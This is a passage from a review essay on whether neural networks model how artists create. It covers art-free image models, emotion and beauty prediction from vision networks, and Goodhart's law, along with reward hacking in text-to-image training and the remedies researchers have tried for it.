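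The art-free model did worse against StyleAligned, a method that copies the style of a reference image without further training. When StyleAligned ran on Stable Diffusion, people chose the art-free model only 31.5% of the time. StyleAligned's style score fell from 0.47 to 0.22 when Ren and her colleagues ran it on the art-free model. Training on art evidently gives a model something that StyleAligned can use.

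Another check supports the claim that the model had not learned art beforehand. Ren and her colleagues searched for a prompt that would make the model produce a van Gogh without changing its weights. They found none, but the same search succeeded with Stable Diffusion. The painter Alan Kenny, who let them train an adapter on 11 of his works, recognized himself in the results but called them "compositionally" weak.

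*Opt-In Art* shows that a model can learn to imitate a style with very little earlier exposure to art. It doesn't test whether a model could produce a style with none, because each adapter learned from real paintings. Evans had also excluded image-generating models for two reasons. Some of them train on art, a problem that Ren and her colleagues largely fixed. But all of them are trained to make images, whereas human vision evolved to recognize objects and perhaps not to produce pictures. Ren and her colleagues also concede that photography has aesthetic aims of its own, so Evans's worry about photos applies to their work.

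### Inventing a style from none

Abrahamsen and Yao (2023), in *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data*, tried the harder task. They trained one network to turn a photo into a series of brush strokes and a second to reconstruct the photo from the finished painting. If *s* is the photo, *p* the painting and *D*(*p*) the reconstruction, training minimizes

difference between *D*(*p*) and *s* + β × difference between *p* and *s*

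The first term lets the painting be abstract, as long as the second network can recover the subject from it. The second term keeps the painting fairly close to the photo, and β sets the weight of this term. The painting's look comes from what the simulated brush can do, much as in Evans's imagined woodcut program. Nothing in the formula refers to a style. Abrahamsen and Yao took all the training photos themselves. The system painted a dandelion and a pigeon.

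Without the second term, the system inverted light and dark about half the time. The second network could decode a negative as easily as a positive, so the paintings worked as a code between the two networks but weren't good pictures for people. This supports Evans's view that the target has to be something like the human visual system, rather than any network that can decode the paintings.

In a second procedure, Abrahamsen and Yao used style transfer with another photo in place of the style painting, then painted the result with the brush. This gives a user some control over the style without showing the system any art. They present the work as a proof of concept, don't claim to match a human artist's sense of beauty, and report no test with viewers. Their paintings show that a medium and a goal can produce a style that nobody supplied, and Evans thinks the first artists could have started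 this way. However, two people who knew about painting designed both the brush and the goal.

### What the images lack

Even if exposure to art is unnecessary, the model might explain only a small part of what artists do. Evans listed four things that human art has and the network images lack: coherence, the invention of new styles, emotion and beauty, and the communication of ideas and experiences. He thought his model could eventually achieve the first three to some degree.

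The faces in Deep Dream images are often lopsided, and objects turn up in random places. Evans blamed this partly on ImageNet, because labeling its photos correctly doesn't require checking whether a scene makes sense. He expected better recognition systems to produce more coherent images. He suggested creating new styles by optimizing the style along with the picture. A program might adjust the palette, brush size and thickness of oil paint to make landscapes that evoke positive emotions, and he guessed the result would look more like Monet or Turner than Egon Schiele.

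Evans was less hopeful about ideas, and used a painting of a war to explain why. Such a painting can convey what happened and what the people in it felt and thought. Feature visualization can only draw on what the network has learned, so it can't convey any of this if the network has never learned about the war. Style transfer could produce the painting if someone supplied the right content image, but that person would have done the important part.

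Steiner argued on LessWrong that the problem went further, because much art depends on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. He thought an AI trained on patriotic paintings might make more of them, but only a system with theory of mind would come up with one without having seen any. His second example, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, was a painter who puts little blobs on a bridge because he knows viewers will see them as people.

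Evans replied that a network could make patriotic paintings without theory of mind or patriotic paintings to copy. If people labeled a large set of photos with the feelings they evoke, photos of parades, winning national teams and famous buildings would get patriotic labels, and a program could then optimize an image for those labels. If patriotic scenes also evoke strong feelings, optimizing for intensity of feeling alone might be enough. He noted that Facebook had already trained models on Instagram hashtags, some of which concern patriotism, so someone could try the experiment right away.

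This answers the narrow version of Steiner's challenge. A program could probably find images that stir patriotic feelings in the people who did the labelling. But those people supply the knowledge of how viewers feel, and the experimenter decides that patriotism is worth painting. Steiner was asking where that decision comes from. Evans accepted that theory of mind matters in general, and said a model that could produce all human art would probably need human-level general intelligence. He also agreed that networks would struggle to predict some quirks of human sight, such as those behind optical illusions.

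### Emotion and beauty without emotion labels

Evans attributed the missing emotion to ImageNet's labels, which include dogs but not sadness or nostalgia. Someone who sees a German Shepherd running at them recognizes a dog and also feels fear, but a recognition net learns only to recognize the dog. He proposed adding emotional and aesthetic labels to the training photos.

Later work suggests that networks need fewer such labels than he thought. In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) studied 180 vision networks, none of them trained specifically to predict feelings. People had rated 900 images for beauty, arousal (how strong a feeling the image evokes) and valence (how pleasant that feeling is). For each layer of each network, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the activations to the average ratings of all but one image, then used it to predict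 the rating of the image left out.

The predictions of the 72 networks trained to recognize objects had an average correlation with the real ratings of 0.69 for arousal, 0.66 for valence and 0.75 for beauty. To allow for disagreement between raters, Conwell and his colleagues squared each correlation and divided it by the square of the ratings' reliability. For beauty this gives about 0.75² / 0.99², or 57% of the variation that any model could explain. The best network trained only on images reached 73% across all the ratings.

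Unlike style transfer, this ability depends on training. All 72 networks did worse with random weights, and the deepest layers predicted best. Networks trained on the same photos did equally well with or without category labels. Words also seem to add little. In *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (2024), Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues found that machine-written captions alone predicted beauty much less accurately than the images did.

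These results count against the strong form of Evans's claim, because a network trained only on vision already contains much of the information about feeling. Labels are still needed, because the final weighted sum has to be fitted to human ratings to show which of the network's features people find beautiful. But the fitting took only several hundred rated images, far fewer than retraining on a new emotional dataset would require. Arousal, valence and beauty are also coarse measures, and a network that predicts them may still be unable to distinguish nostalgia from peacefulness.

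The predictions were worst for art. On a second set of images, rated only for beauty, the average correlation was 0.88 for faces and 0.45 for artworks. Much of this gap is probably because the raters agreed with one another far less about art than about landscapes. Weighted sums fitted to the artworks also did poorly at predicting ratings of the photos in the first set. Evans had said it was unclear whether people's responses to natural scenes would predict their responses to abstract paintings, and the poor predictions from art to photos are a reason to doubt that they would.

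CLIP did better on the artworks, explaining an estimated 92% of the explainable variation, compared with 62% for the best ImageNet network, though both estimates are very uncertain. CLIP was trained on a great deal of art, along with captions that may call it beautiful, so its advantage could come from the art or the captions.

### Conflicting cues instead of superstimuli

Hertzmann's *Aesthetics of Neural Network Art* offers a different explanation of why people find neural images striking. It argues that an image is interesting when it combines realistic visual cues in an unusual way. A blue apple has the shape and texture of an apple but the wrong colour, so the viewer looks again to work out what it is. Deep Dream keeps the layout of a scene but fills in the details with parts of unrelated objects. Style transfer renders a real scene in a texture that doesn't belong to it, and White's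 prints put the cues for an object into strokes that look abstract. Networks suit this kind of art because they model the cues in real photos, which an artist can then keep or alter.

Evans and Hertzmann agree that these images work on ordinary vision but disagree about what makes them intense. Evans attributes the intensity to the image activating the visual system's features more strongly than real objects do, while Hertzmann attributes it to features that contradict one another. Neither tested this on viewers. An experiment could compare images that exaggerate every cue consistently, as a good caricature does, with images whose cues conflict but are no stronger than in a photo.

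The history of Deep Dream fits Hertzmann's account somewhat better. He notes that its images fascinated people but lost their appeal within a year or two, as the same dogs and eyeballs kept appearing. Conflict between cues should become less interesting as viewers get used to it, whereas a superstimulus account needs a further assumption to explain why the response fades. But Hertzmann's theory is narrower, because he distinguishes interest from beauty and doesn't try to explain how people recognize a stylized bull.

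In his account, exposure also plays a role that it doesn't play in Evans's hypothesis. A blue apple is less odd now than it once was, and Andy Warhol's portraits in unnatural colours must have surprised their first viewers more than they surprise anyone today. Someone who had never seen art might recognize everything in a picture but find different parts of it interesting than someone who had.

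## When an image is optimized for a predicted human response

Evans argues from how a network responds to an image to how people respond. This works only while the network's response predicts people's, and Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect that it will stop doing so under hard optimization. Evans's paper doesn't mention the law. The connection comes from later work, mostly on training image generators to please people. Two of his footnotes raise related points. In one, Evans says that his style transfer images do not look "adversarial", meaning that they don't fool the network with patterns people can't see. In the other, he notes that a single network guides the search while humans view the result, and suggests experiments with several networks.

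### A toy example of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes the measure hard. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces it to Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Here the goal is for people to like a picture, and the measure could be a network's predicted rating.

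As an invented example, suppose that liking depends only on colour saturation, *s*, and equals 6*s* − *s*². A researcher who doesn't know this formula collects ratings at *s* = 0 and *s* = 2, gets 0 and 8, and uses the straight line through those two points, 4*s*, as the proxy.

| Saturation | Proxy (4*s*) | Actual liking (6*s* − *s*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 |
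| 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 |

When *s* is between 0 and 2, the proxy is never wrong by more than 1. But a program that maximizes the proxy will keep raising the saturation. Liking peaks at *s* = 3 and then falls, and at *s* = 6 the proxy is 24 while liking is back to 0. The ratings were accurate, but the researcher had none for pictures as saturated as the ones the program made.

*Embedded Agency* calls this extremal Goodhart, because optimization goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. Choosing basketball players by height alone is a milder failure, because height is an imperfect guide to skill even among people of ordinary height. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends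 on the probability of very large gaps between the proxy and the goal. The toy example shows the strong form, though it would have shown the weak form if liking had levelled off at 9.

The superstimulus property in Evans's definition of Sensory Optimization sends the search into just this range, where nobody has checked the proxy.

### Does a network understand what it creates?

Evans inferred that a network which can create stylized images must also understand them. This inference holds only if people can see in the images what the network detects. Unconstrained feature visualization tends to produce noise, and nobody would say that a network which detects a fox in that noise has understood a picture of a fox.

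Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether they do. They took photos of animals from nine categories, including dogs, crabs and insects, and used a network to compute small changes to the pixels. Some changes were meant only to stop the network from giving the right answer, and others to make it give a particular wrong answer. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and the researchers measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. On this scale two ordinary photos are typically about 130 apart, and random changes of up to 30 don't stop people from recognizing a photo. The main results used a limit of 30. People recruited online saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then picked one of the nine categories.

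When a robust network guided the changes, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the animal in the original image. When the changes were aimed at a target category, people picked that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size from an ordinary network barely affected people's answers and did not move them toward the target. Blending in part of a photo of the target animal didn't work either.

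The inference from creating to understanding therefore fails for an ordinary network when the only constraint is the size of the change. People still see a dog in the altered image that the network classifies as a crab. The inference holds up much better for a robust network, which helps Evans's argument because his clearest dogs, birds and insects came from one. Training a network to ignore tiny pixel changes apparently pushes it toward features that people also use.

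The match is only partial. Changes had to be about twice as large to shift people's answers as much as those of a second robust network. More robustness wasn't always better, since the network with intermediate robustness, out of three robust networks, shifted people's answers most efficiently. The nine-way choice may also exaggerate the effect, because someone can choose "crab" from a list of nine without having the impression of seeing a crab. When the search started from random noise, people picked the target 70% of the time, although the pictures for some categories were often unconvincing. The experiment used altered photos, so it doesn't show that a robust network would recognize the people in a Picasso.

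### Images made for the brain

Evans's hypothesis is about activation in the visual system, and the labels people choose are only indirect evidence of it. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, measured activation directly in macaques. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the highest stage of the pathway that recognizes objects. On the first day they recorded the responses of about ten sites to some 10,000 photos. Overnight they fitted a robust network to those responses and used it to alter new photos, for example so that one site would respond more while the other sites' responses stayed the same. The next day they showed the monkeys the altered photos.

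The method worked well. One site fired between 54 and 294 times a second for the unaltered photos and averaged 514 for the altered ones, though the researchers could hardly see the changes to the photos.

This complicates Evans's superstimulus explanation of why some images look intense, because these photos drove a site far beyond its normal range and still looked ordinary. The comparison isn't exact, since the neural recordings came from monkeys and the judgments of the pictures came from people. Deep Dream also excites a whole layer at once, whereas this method targeted a few sites. Still, very strong activation of some high-level neurons is evidently not enough to make a picture striking.

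The experiment also shows how optimization magnifies a model's errors. The fitted model ranked the possible targets fairly well by how far the researchers could push them, but it predicted larger and cleaner effects than they measured. To find out why, they repeated the procedure on a simulated monkey made of units from the same network. Even with as much fitting data as ImageNet could supply, the ratio of intended to unintended effects was five times worse than predicted. A search for the highest predicted effect will favour images on which fitting errors inflate the prediction, so a model that is accurate on ordinary photos can still overestimate the effects of images it helps to design.

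In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) recorded people watching film clips with fMRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They used the recordings to fit a model that predicts the response at each point in the visual cortex from a weighted sum of activations in an ordinary neural network trained on ImageNet. They then optimized images, starting from noise, to maximize the predicted response of a whole region. The images for an area that responds to faces contained recognizable parts of faces, and those for an area that responds to scenes looked like scenes.

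Shinkle and Lescroart showed these images to two people in the scanner. In both, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to images made for the other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and only in the face area for the other. Images based on the average predictions for four people also worked on four new people, with significant differences in three regions.

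This is the most direct support for Evans's claim that a search through a recognition net can find images with a chosen effect on the human visual system. It doesn't show that the images were superstimuli, because they were compared only with images made for other brain regions. An ordinary photo of a face might have activated the face area more strongly. The ordinary network, which failed with people in 2023, may have succeeded here because Shinkle and Lescroart applied the usual constraints of feature visualization, or because they fitted it to brain recordings.

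Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, did compare an optimized image with a natural face, but only inside a model. TRIBE v2 predicts fMRI responses from the activations of a network trained on video. Their optimized image had a predicted response of 0.339 in the face area, compared with 0.080 for a photo of a face and 0.039 for a line drawing of one. They used only one photo and one drawing and scanned nobody, so the fourfold difference between the optimized image and the photo is an untested prediction.

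Bladon and Bent's images also give a reason to doubt that it would fully hold. When they let the search use colour, the predicted response rose slightly, to 0.343, but the image gained a pink and teal tint and a fine texture that they consider adversarial. Among the grey images, the one with the strongest predicted response was not the most face-like. They recommend choosing representative images by eye, which in effect uses a person to correct the proxy.

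### Optimizing for beauty

Evans proposed training a network on photos with aesthetic labels. A program could then optimize images for the beauty the network predicts. But good predictions on ordinary photos would not show that the network predicts well on optimized images, just as the line's fit at *s* = 0 and *s* = 2 does not show that it is accurate at other values of *s*.

Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) tried something close to Evans's proposal in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*. They took an image generator that turns random noise into a picture, kept its weights fixed, and adjusted the noise over 500 steps to raise an aesthetic score. That score rose, but two other scores that predict people's preferences, and were not used in the optimization, fell steadily, and the pictures became cartoon-like.

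Most work of this kind changes the generator instead. The generator makes several images for a prompt, a scoring network rates them, and training makes images like the higher-rated ones more likely. Researchers call the rating a reward, and they call it "reward hacking" when the reward rises while the pictures get worse.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generator on HPS, a score fitted to people's choices between images. The pictures became vivid and then oversaturated, much as in the toy example. Objects also became deformed, with bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Similar distortions appeared when the reward was for including the requested objects rather than for beauty.

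In a separate test, Hong and her colleagues gave several scoring networks 202 pairs of images, each with one sound image and one with an obvious flaw. A widely used aesthetic score rated the flawed image higher in 118 pairs, slightly worse than guessing. HPS did so in 94. An aesthetic score isn't meant to detect anatomical errors, and a picture with an extra arm may have nicer colours. But training a generator on such a score doesn't teach it to avoid extra arms.

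Other studies found different shortcuts. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that common scores overvalue bright light, high contrast, sharp detail and pictures centred on people. When a prompt asked only for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, a generator trained on one of these scores added a person, and the picture still scored highly. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) also describes added people, along with a drift toward anime when the prompt doesn't ask for realism. In that study, the reward and a second score rose together early in training, and the second score stalled or fell only later, so an early check would have shown no problem.

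More human data doesn't remove the difficulty. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a scoring network on about 5 million votes in which people chose between two images. When they optimized a strong generator for this score alone, the score kept rising while picture quality levelled off and then declined. An AI judge preferred even the best version from that run to the original generator in only 51% of comparisons. For a second generator, the figure was 27%.

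### What constraints and combined scores can fix

One remedy is to keep the search close to familiar images. Hwang and his colleagues added a penalty that keeps the adjusted noise statistically similar to the random noise the generator normally receives. With the penalty, the aesthetic score and the two unused scores all improved. In the toy example, this is like forbidding any saturation above 2. The program then stops at a liking of 8, close to the maximum of 9, without anyone knowing the true formula, but it can never find the best picture, at *s* = 3. This drawback could be serious for art, since a new style is by definition unlike the familiar images.

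Another remedy is a better predictor. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared scores by how often they matched people's choices, and found that the less accurate ones were easier to exploit. CLIP matched people's choices about 60% of the time and the most accurate score about 88%. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen by 7% and the most accurate score had fallen by 4%.

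Ba and her colleagues also argue that combining scores only partly solves the problem, because some prompts allow higher scores than others. If training pushes every picture toward the same target, a picture that already has the highest score it can legitimately earn can get closer only by exploiting errors. They instead based each prompt's target on the best images the generator had made for it, and people preferred the results nearly 80% of the time.

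Researchers can also penalize known faults. Hong and her colleagues built a detector for visual flaws from about 200 example images and added it to the reward. The detector picked the unflawed image in 161 of the 202 pairs. Generators trained with it made more realistic pictures, but these often scored lower on the benchmark's measure of beauty. For the smaller generator trained on HPS, realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58 and the aesthetic rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55. The lower beauty scores were probably due in part to the pictures losing their excess colour.

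Ban and his colleagues combined their preference score with a checklist of what each prompt asked for and a penalty for unrequested additions. They applied the penalty only when the prompt left no room for invention, because applying it everywhere could turn a background flat white. They also used detectors for two faults from earlier results, garbled writing and unwanted photorealism. In one case, the prompt asked for the style of the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow, but the trained generator produced something closer to a photo.

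When one of these detectors finds a fault, it caps the image's preference score at 0. If an image contains garbled writing, for example, a score of 1.5 drops to 0, while a score of −0.5 stays the same. An image without the fault earns nothing extra, since a bonus would give the generator another score to exploit. When Ban and his colleagues replaced the cap with a bonus for passing the detectors, the generator's win rate against the original fell from 63% to 53%.

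The final version averaged the weights of two generators, one trained with the vetoes and one without. It gained 69 points on a public leaderboard where people vote without knowing which model made which image. On the usual Elo scale, that corresponds to winning about 60% of votes against the original. This is better evidence than most of the results above, which rely on other scoring networks or AI judges that are themselves proxies for human judgment. For example, the second score in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* was PickScore, one of the two scores that Ban and his colleagues found they could raise while quality fell. However, a veto works only against faults that somebody has already noticed.

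### Artists who look at their own work

None of these studies observed artists, so applying them to Evans's account requires inference. An artist who steps back from the canvas judges it with a human visual system, whereas a program relies on a prediction of how that system will respond. A painter can therefore notice a third arm on a figure that a network may score highly. Artists also search slowly and usually start from earlier pictures, which keeps them near images whose effects they know. Sensory Optimization is thus less likely to fail when artists do it than in the experiments on generators, at least if the goal is an effect on the eye.

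If the goal is to make pictures that viewers value, the artist's own response is itself a proxy. Bright colour, strong contrast and a human face may hold anyone's attention for a moment, including the artist's, so the artist won't discover by looking again that the picture has little else to offer. If successive artists each keep whatever holds people's attention most, they could move a long way towards such pictures without anyone noticing a mistake. Deep Dream's short-lived appeal shows how quickly people can lose interest. To find out whether a picture has this problem, an artist would need to know what people think of it after living with it for some time.
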